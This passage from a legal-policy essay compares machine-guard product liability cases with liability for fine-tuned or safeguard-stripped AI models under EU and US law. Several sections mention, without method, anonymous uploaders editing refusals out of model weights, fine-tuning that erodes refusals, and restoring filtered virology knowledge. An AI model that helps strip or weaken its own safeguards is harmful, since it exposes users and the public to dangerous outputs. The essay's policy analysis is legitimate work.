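New York's rule did not settle whether a manufacturer that needn't design against the removal of a guard must still warn about it. That question arose after Luis Liriano, a 17-year-old recent immigrant in his first week at a New York grocery store, lost his right hand and lower forearm in a meat grinder. The manufacturer, Hobart, had sold the grinder in 1961 with a guard, which the store later removed. Hobart learned that many customers were removing guards and began putting warnings on new grinders in 1962, but Liriano's had no such warning.

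The federal court asked New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, for guidance. In *Liriano v. Hobart Corp.* (1998), the judges answered that a manufacturer can be liable for failing to warn even when it isn't liable for the design. They reasoned that a warning costs less than a tamper-proof machine, and that a court can judge a warning without estimating the effect of every alteration a designer might have foreseen. They also reasoned that the manufacturer is best placed to learn of removals because it receives reports from many customers. But they worried that too many warnings would obscure the useful ones, and added that someone who already knows the danger, or who helped remove the guard, may not need a warning.

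The case then went back to the federal court, where Guido Calabresi, by now a judge, wrote the Second Circuit's opinion in *Liriano v. Hobart Corporation* (1999). Hobart argued that everyone knows meat grinders are dangerous. Calabresi replied that a warning can also be used to tell people about a safer alternative. For example, a road sign that points to a flatter road is useful even to drivers who can see that the hill ahead is steep. A jury could therefore find that Hobart should have told workers that guards existed and that they should use the grinder only with one.

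The first jury had put 5 percent of the liability on Hobart and 95 percent on the store. A second jury found Liriano one-third responsible for his own injury. The table compares the juries' percentages in the three cases. For Liriano's case, it splits the remaining two-thirds between Hobart and the store in the first jury's 5-to-95 ratio.

| Machine | What happened to the guard | Makers and sellers | Employer or owner | Others | Result on appeal |
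|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moulding machine | Employer cut a hole in it | 40 | 60 | 0 | Claim dismissed |
| Meat grinder | Employer removed it | 3.3 | 63.3 | 33.3 (the worker) | Upheld |
| Post hole digger | It wore out and the owner removed it | 67 | 30 | 3 (the stepfather) | Upheld |

Three cases are too few to show a pattern, but the shares make some sense. The store could have prevented the injury by leaving the guard in place, while Hobart could only have added a label. The companies behind the digger could apparently have fitted a shield that lasted.

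Bowbeer and Killoran (1999), in *Liriano v. Hobart Corp*, doubt that a label would have saved Liriano's hand. (Bowbeer was a lawyer for the manufacturer 3M, and Killoran was a partner in a law firm.) They point out that Liriano couldn't read English. The grinder had also once carried a label telling users to keep their fingers out and push the meat with a stick, but the label had disappeared by the time of the accident. And the guard had stayed on for more than 30 years, held by three rivets that somebody had to destroy to remove it. The digger gives another reason for doubt, since it had stickers warning people not to operate it without its shields.

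Jon Newman, another judge on the case, pointed out that a driver can easily take another road, but a supermarket employee can't so easily insist on another machine. Newman also noticed an odd incentive to leave guards off, since a manufacturer that fitted one might have to pay for not warning about its removal, while one that never fitted a guard might escape liability. Newman doubted that manufacturers would respond this way, partly because a cheap notice avoids the problem.

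A warning should work better for the hospital software firm than it would have for Liriano. The firm may not know that harmless data can weaken refusals, and it can act on the warning because it decides how to train the model. A list of safer training settings, good safety examples and suitable tests would help it more than a general statement that fine-tuning may affect safety, just as directions to the flatter road help a driver more than a sign about the steep hill.

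Such a warning is also worth writing even if very few firms follow it. Suppose it costs the developer $5,000 to prepare. As in the earlier comparison of developers and modifiers, a firm that follows it spends $2,000 on testing and prevents $8,000 of expected harm. Each such firm produces a net gain of $6,000, so the warning is worth its cost if one firm out of 1,000 follows it.

The warning wouldn't stop the anonymous uploader, who already knows that the safeguards are gone. It may also get lost, like the old label on the grinder, when people post copies of a model without its documentation. And the lack of a warning doesn't guarantee that a claim against the manufacturer will succeed. *Second Circuit Upholds Dismissal in Meat Grinder Injury Case*, a summary of a 2024 decision by the law firm Winston & Strawn, describes a butcher's apprentice who lost an arm after co-workers had removed a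 grinder's guard to work faster. The courts dismissed both the design claim and the warning claim.

### One altered copy, thousands of users

A sturdier safeguard is much less effective for an AI model than for a machine, because an uploader has to remove the model's safeguards only once. Plastic Jewel had to cut a new hole in every machine it bought, and each hole endangered only the people who worked at that machine.

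Suppose 50 factories want to cut holes in their gates, and a tougher gate stops 90 percent of them. Workers at 45 factories are then safe. Now suppose 50 people try to strip a published model and a better defence stops each of them with a probability of 90 percent. If n people try and each succeeds with probability q, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ,

which here is 99.5 percent. The stripped copy almost certainly appears online anyway. Even a defence that stopped each person 99 percent of the time would leave a 39 percent chance. (The formula assumes that the attempts are independent. In reality, a defence that beats one skilled person may well beat the next, so the true chance could be lower.)

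The New York court said that a manufacturer needn't design a product that is impossible to abuse. Courts can still usefully require machine guards that are hard to remove, because these protect most workers. But hard-to-remove safeguards in published model weights protect hardly anyone against deliberate removal, so the court's limit excludes nearly every duty that would make a difference there.

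Accidental erosion of refusals is different because each firm fine-tunes its own copy and usually has its own users. If sturdier refusals survived harmless fine-tuning at 90 percent of firms, those firms' patients would be safer whatever happened at the others. The machine cases are therefore a better guide to the hospital firm's situation than to the uploader's.

### Proving what caused the harm

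A developer could also argue that its model didn't cause the injury, because the hospital firm chose to fine-tune it and the patient got the dangerous answer from the altered weights. In New York, this argument could defeat a claim about the model's design if the court treats the fine-tuning as a substantial modification that caused the injury. In New Jersey, the original defect only has to be one of the causes. The developer would also find it hard to argue that it couldn't have foreseen such a well-documented problem.

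An expert with a record of the patient's conversation and copies of both models could run the same conversation through each model 100 times. This is one advantage over cases involving machines, since nobody could repeat Liriano's accident with a guard on the grinder.

Suppose the original model gives the dangerous answer 5 times and the fine-tuned model gives it 60 times. About 55 of the fine-tuned model's 60 dangerous answers, or 92 percent, then result from the fine-tuning. Civil courts usually require a claim to be more likely true than not, so the patient could easily prove that the fine-tuning caused the harm.

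To prove a design claim against the developer, the expert would have to apply the same fine-tuning to a version with stronger refusals. If that version gives the dangerous answer 40 times, stronger refusals would have prevented only a third of the 60 dangerous answers, and the claim fails. If it gives the answer 20 times, they would have prevented two-thirds, and the developer's design is also a cause. The two parties' percentages can add up to more than 100, because many of the same answers would have been prevented if either party had taken care.

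A claim about a missing warning may be easier to prove. Hobart argued that Liriano had no evidence that a label would have changed anything. Calabresi, writing for the Second Circuit, answered that if an omission is careless because it tends to cause a certain kind of injury, and that injury happens, the defendant must produce evidence that the omission made no difference. A developer that hid a known weakness might then have to show that the hospital firm would have ignored the warning. Bowbeer and Killoran object that this lets juries assume that warnings work. Their objection has some force for a label on a grinder, but a firm's testing records could show fairly well whether it usually acted on safety advice.

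### Whether released weights are a product

Product liability rules apply only to products, and it is doubtful whether a free file of model weights is one. Ramakrishnan lists open-source release, and the storage and transmission of weights, among the limits on the scope of products liability. Section 402A refers to the condition in which a product "is sold", which does not fit a free download well. The Third Restatement covers "sale or distribution", which fits better, but a court would still have to accept that the weights are a product.

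In Robinson's case, New York's highest court described a test for defective design that is close to Hand's test for negligence. The choice between the two tests therefore matters less to the developer than it might seem. A developer that skipped a cheap and effective precaution could lose under either test, and one that had no such precaution available could win under either.

Whether weights count as a product matters more for everyone else who handles the model. Under New York law, anyone in the chain of distribution can be strictly liable for a defectively designed product. The jury assigned 2 percent of the liability, or about $176,000, to the shop that sold the post hole digger, even though the shop didn't design the shield. If weights were a product, courts might treat a site that hosts them as a distributor and hold it liable for flaws in models it had never examined. Under negligence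 law, an injured person would have to show that the site itself had been careless.

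## Do current rules for modified models fall on the cheaper avoider?

New Jersey's test for an altered machine is whether the change made it more dangerous, while the main European test for a modified AI model is how much computing the change took. The European Commission (2025) set the European test in guidelines on the EU's AI Act, which it enforces against developers of general-purpose models.

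The Act puts most duties for these models on the "provider", normally the developer. Providers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A few very powerful models count as having "systemic risk", and their providers must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

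These duties don't determine who compensates an injured person, but they could influence the outcome. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, expect courts to look to the Act when deciding how much care a company owed. Some countries, including Germany, also let people sue over a breach of a law meant to protect them.

### A threshold measured in computing

Under the guidelines, a modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modifier used more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other model.

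At six operations per parameter for every token, fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters on 10 million tokens takes

6 × 70 billion × 10 million = 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations.

The threshold, a third of 10²⁵ operations, is about 800,000 times the computation used in the fine-tuning. At $4 an hour for a chip running at a third of its top speed, the fine-tuning would cost about $14, and reaching the threshold would cost about $11 million.

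If the modifier knows the original figure, the number of parameters cancels out, and the modifier reaches the threshold by training on about a third as many tokens as the developer did. The Commission chose a relative threshold partly to avoid disadvantaging people who modify small models. The table applies the threshold to three modifications, assuming that the hospital software firm's model was originally trained on 15 trillion tokens.

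| Modification | Tokens used | Tokens needed to become a provider | Distance from the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital firm's fine-tuning on 10,000 examples | 5 million | 5 trillion | 1,000,000 times too small |
| Restoring the biology that O'Brien and colleagues had filtered out | 305 million | 183 billion | 600 times too small |
| Editing refusals out of the weights | No training | 5 trillion | Never reaches it |

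The computing threshold misses all three kinds of modification, although in each case the modifier could have prevented some harm more cheaply than the developer. Removing safeguards takes very little computing, and the amount of computing a modifier uses has little to do with how much danger it adds.

The threshold does cover very heavy retraining, which few companies can afford. Hacker and Holweg cite an estimate that training after the pre-training stage may have taken 40 percent of all the computing for OpenAI's o1 model. That is two-thirds as much as the earlier training took, so a company that did the same to another developer's model would be well over the limit. That company should also be the one to pay for harm, because it could afford thorough tests and the original developer could hardly predict the result. But the threshold would also cover a company that trained a model on trillions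 of tokens of harmless Finnish text.

The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the criterion and calls it mainly forward-looking. It justifies the rule partly by arguing that an original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change a model's systemic risk. But an original provider can't reasonably foresee how the biology company's much smaller modification will change that risk either.

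A small modification could still make the modifier a provider, because the one-third figure is only indicative and removing the refusals from a very powerful model might significantly change its systemic risk. This looks unlikely in practice. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", when they use more than a third of the original computing. However, the guidelines don't bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

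There is a reasonable case for a high threshold. A small firm that became the provider of a model with systemic risk would take on duties meant for the largest AI companies, and these could cost far more than the roughly $20,000 of testing that would protect its patients. A modifier of an ordinary model has to document only its own changes and data. But neither set of duties requires the hospital firm to check whether its model still refuses dangerous requests, even though that check is cheap and useful.

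### Who answers for smaller changes?

In *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the law firm Orrick points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines settle who must keep a modified model compliant when the change is too small to make the modifier a new provider. Orrick infers that the original provider keeps this responsibility, even though somebody else made the change. It is also unclear whether several small modifications count together.

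If Orrick is right, the developer has a duty that it often can't perform, because modifiers don't have to tell it what they have done. Orrick suggests that developers use their contracts to require reports, audits and compensation for fines, which might work with the hospital firm but not with an anonymous uploader. A developer that restricts modification too much could also lose the Act's exemptions for free and open-source models, although the Commission allows proportionate restrictions for safety.

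One of those exemptions seems mistaken on cost grounds. The developer of an ordinary open-source model doesn't have to document it for companies that build on it, yet telling them how its safeguards fail is one of the few things a developer can do more cheaply than anyone else. To qualify for the exemption, the developer must publish some information about the model's capabilities and limitations. A sensible regulator would read "limitations" to include refusals that weaken during harmless fine-tuning.

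The rule may work better for hosted fine-tuning. The Commission would consider who controls the weights when deciding whether the developer or the customer made a modification. That factor suggests that the host made it, and the host can run general safety tests more cheaply than its customers can.

The Act may not cover the anonymous uploader at all. It applies to models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, even for free, and a hobbyist who posts an altered copy could plausibly argue that the upload wasn't part of one.

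### Rules that depend on what the model is for

Other parts of the AI Act have no computing threshold. They apply stricter rules to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants and some medical devices. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) gives the example of a company that uses a general chatbot to rank job applicants. The company never changes the weights, but it becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has given the chatbot a high-risk purpose. (CERRE is a Brussels research centre, and its project received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft.)

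If the hospital firm's assistant counted as a medical device that needs outside approval, the firm would have to manage the assistant's risks, check its data and show that it was accurate and robust. Those duties would fall on the party that knows the patients and can test medical requests. But lawmakers have postponed these rules until late 2027 or 2028, depending on the system.

When someone turns an existing system into a high-risk one, the original provider must give the new provider information and technical help. The original provider can avoid this duty by stating clearly that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. This exemption makes sense if the ban stops people from making such changes. If they ignore it, the original provider saves a little work, but every modifier has to rediscover what the original provider already knew.

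The Act requires a new assessment of an already high-risk system after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that was unforeseen in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. CERRE wants official guidance on when changes to safeguards, such as replacing a filter, count as substantial. It also suggests periodic checks on whether many small updates have added up to a large one.

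Judging each system separately can still miss a danger. CERRE imagines a hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the score to set how readily it raises an alarm afterwards. The first system's provider retrains it on newer patients, as its original assessment allowed. The scores now mean something slightly different, so the alarms may become less reliable even though nobody has changed the alarm system. A short notice from the first provider and a test by the hospital would probably be the cheapest precautions, but neither system has undergone a substantial modification.

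The EU's newest rule on harmful image systems better targets those who can easily prevent the harm. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a 2026 amendment bans systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Companies had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The ban covers anyone who markets a system for this purpose, anyone who markets a system without reasonable measures to prevent such images, and professional users who generate them. It can apply to a modifier who builds a deepfake tool in 15 minutes at home, as well as a developer that skips an easy safeguard. It may not cover hobbyists who share model files for free, and even if it does, the authorities would have to find them.

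### Adding a review of the risk

Hacker, a law professor, and Holweg, a professor of operations management, would keep the one-third threshold but add what they call consequence scanning. The modifier would list the ways its change could hurt people and consider how severe, how likely and how easy to notice each harm would be. A modifier that found a major new risk would become a provider, however little computing it used.

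In their examples, fine-tuning on well-chosen industrial data usually wouldn't count, while fine-tuning on hate speech would. Connecting a model to an ordinary company archive wouldn't count, but connecting it to a nuclear regulator's files might. Changing the weights to remove refusals would normally count, so in principle the test covers the uploader. It would probably also cover the biology company, because anyone who reviewed a plan to train a model on virology data would think of its misuse.

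The scan could save a lot of money by showing who needs expensive tests. Suppose a scan costs $500, a full set of tests costs $20,000, and 100 out of 1,000 modifiers have risky projects. Scanning everyone and testing the risky projects would cost $2.5 million, compared with $20 million for testing them all. (These figures are invented.)

The scan can miss dangers because people can't always see them in advance. Hacker and Holweg themselves warn that even a little fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour unexpectedly. A scan would probably flag the hospital firm, because patients will rely on its answers. It might pass a homework helper trained on everyday instructions, although such data can badly weaken refusals. The scan would be much safer if every modifier also briefly tested the model's refusals before and after fine-tuning.

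Hacker and Holweg also invoke the cheapest cost avoider directly when they argue that the Act should cover models that only write code. They say it is cheaper for one developer to act than for a thousand companies further down the chain. That holds only for precautions that survive modification. Their proposals are more balanced than this argument, since they would give modifiers some duties, but fewer than providers have. Small firms could use a simpler procedure but would remain liable for harm.

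### Testing the original and the modified model

They also propose that the developer test the original model with standard general tests and publish the results, and that the modifier test its own version in the setting where people will use it. Each would then do the testing it can do cheaply. Running the same tests on both versions would show which problems the modification introduced.

They would also use the comparison to divide liability. If only the modified model gives the harmful answer, the modifier pays. If the original already gave it in a statistically significant share of trials, the developer pays. If both contributed, each may be liable for the whole amount, so the victim can collect from either, and the two can then settle their shares between themselves.

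This is simple enough for a court to use, but it can treat both parties unfairly. In the earlier example, the original model gives a dangerous answer 5 times in 100 and the fine-tuned version 60 times. If a court decided that both parties contributed to a $5 million injury, and the hospital firm had only $500,000, the developer could have to pay the other $4.5 million, even though fine-tuning accounts for about 55 of the 60 dangerous answers.

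The opposite error seems more likely. A developer could release a model that never gives the dangerous answer but whose refusals fail after any harmless fine-tuning. The original would pass the test and the modifier would pay for everything, even if the developer could have built more durable refusals at little cost. Courts have held a manufacturer liable for a shield that wore out in normal use, but a test of the unmodified model can't detect a comparable flaw. Hacker and Holweg partly address this with an exception for developers that fail to warn about known limitations. It would help more if the developer's standard tests included the effect of ordinary fine-tuning.

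The comparison also requires someone to have kept the original model. Hacker and Holweg suggest a voluntary library of unmodified models. If a developer didn't deposit its model, a new law could let courts presume that the original was at fault until the developer showed otherwise. The library would add little for open-weight models, because copies are widely available. It would be more useful for hosted models, because a patient who sues after the host has retired the model may need the company's help to run any test. Storing a copy costs very little compared with training the model.

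### Control over the change

Zhang (2026), in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, argues that the law wrongly treats fine-tuning as an ordinary use of a model. Fine-tuning changes the limits of what a model will do, and Zhang would base liability on who controls that change. Zhang would add a duty of care throughout the fine-tuning process, separate liability for data, and an objective standard for whether a modifier should have foreseen new abilities. Modifiers would also have to disclose risks and keep records.

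Control is a fairly good guide to who can prevent harm cheaply. The biology company chose the virology data and decides who gets the weights, so it would be responsible for a leak of its version. An objective standard also stops a modifier from escaping liability by never learning that fine-tuning can weaken refusals. Records are cheap to keep and would make it much easier for an injured patient to prove what happened.

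But the party in control can't always prevent harm most cheaply. The hospital firm controls its fine-tuning completely, yet the developer can find safe training settings more cheaply. In hosted fine-tuning, the customer controls the data and the host controls the weights, so control alone doesn't identify one responsible party.

Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, combines control with foreseeability, benefit and capability, and explains the Act's lighter duties for open-source developers by the control they give up on release. Losing control is a good reason not to make developers monitor every copy. But they still had full control when they could have filtered the training data and tested a worsened version, so it is a poor reason to excuse them from those steps.

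*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) takes a different approach, dividing liability by what each party intended. Stripping a model's safeguards then reduces the developer's share and increases the share of those who deploy or use the model. This suits deliberate removal but offers little guidance on accidental erosion, since the hospital firm never meant to weaken anything. The paper also considers a system borrowed from American pollution law, in which each contributor pays a share unless it proves that it shouldn't. That could help when several companies have modified the same model in turn and the victim can't tell which of them caused the problem.

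### The revised Product Liability Directive

A revised EU law on defective products applies from 9 December 2026 and explicitly covers software, including AI. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and makes it available to others counts as its manufacturer. Victims have to prove that the product was defective and caused their injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can presume part of what victims must prove when the technology is very complex.

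According to Hacker and Holweg, the new manufacturer isn't liable for a defect in a part that it didn't change. The original manufacturer stays liable for modifications within its own control. A company that hosts fine-tuning on its servers could therefore have trouble blaming its customer for everything. Under these rules, liability falls roughly on whoever could have prevented the defect.

Whether a modifier is treated as a manufacturer depends largely on what counts as a substantial modification. Hacker and Holweg argue that courts should take the definition from the AI Act, so that every new provider is also a new manufacturer. A court that did so might also adopt the one-third computing threshold from the Commission's guidelines, which would let nearly every modifier avoid being treated as a manufacturer. It would have good reason not to, because the Commission states that its guidelines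 apply only to the AI Act, and the Act's own definition of a substantial modification doesn't mention computing. Even if a court did adopt the threshold, the hospital firm could still be a manufacturer because it sells its own assistant.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) lists this kind of liability, for whoever deploys a modified model, among the remedies for fine-tuning that removes safeguards. But the directive covers only some kinds of harm. The hospital patient could get compensation, because the directive covers death and personal injury. It also covers damage to consumers' property and data, but not the losses of the company whose network the intruder broke into. Discrimination and most injuries to reputation or privacy remain under national law, where the victim usually has to prove fault. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity,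 so it often won't apply to the uploader.

### Rules in the United States

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, also had a computing threshold. It would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new model only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. That many operations is about seven million times the computing in the example of a 70-billion-parameter model.

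Below that level, the original developer would have had to take reasonable care that modified copies didn't create an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. This would have given developers a reason to filter their data and to test what a model can do once its refusals are removed, which they can do more cheaply than anyone else. But the duty wouldn't have applied to the biology company, which was better placed to control the danger it had added. The bill covered only very expensive models and extreme harms, so it wouldn't have helped the hospital patient.

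California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, explicitly covers modifiers. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The hospital firm therefore can't use that defense, but it can still argue that it didn't cause the injury or that the developer shares the fault. A court still has to compare what the firm and the developer could have done to prevent the injury.

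The AI LEAD Act, a bill that US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would go further by creating a federal product liability claim for harm from AI systems. It would treat a company that deploys a system as a developer if the company had substantially modified it. The hospital firm would therefore be covered however much computing power it used for the modification. The bill would also largely remove the doubt over whether software counts as a product. It would help less with the uploader, because the victim would still have to identify them.

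In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published a model bill on product liability for states to adopt. It defines a frontier model partly by what the model can do, "whether through initial design or subsequent fine-tuning". A cheap modification that adds a dangerous ability could bring a model under the bill, which improves on counting computing operations. But if courts then held the original developer liable for abilities that the biology company had added from its own data, the party with less chance of preventing the harm would pay for it.
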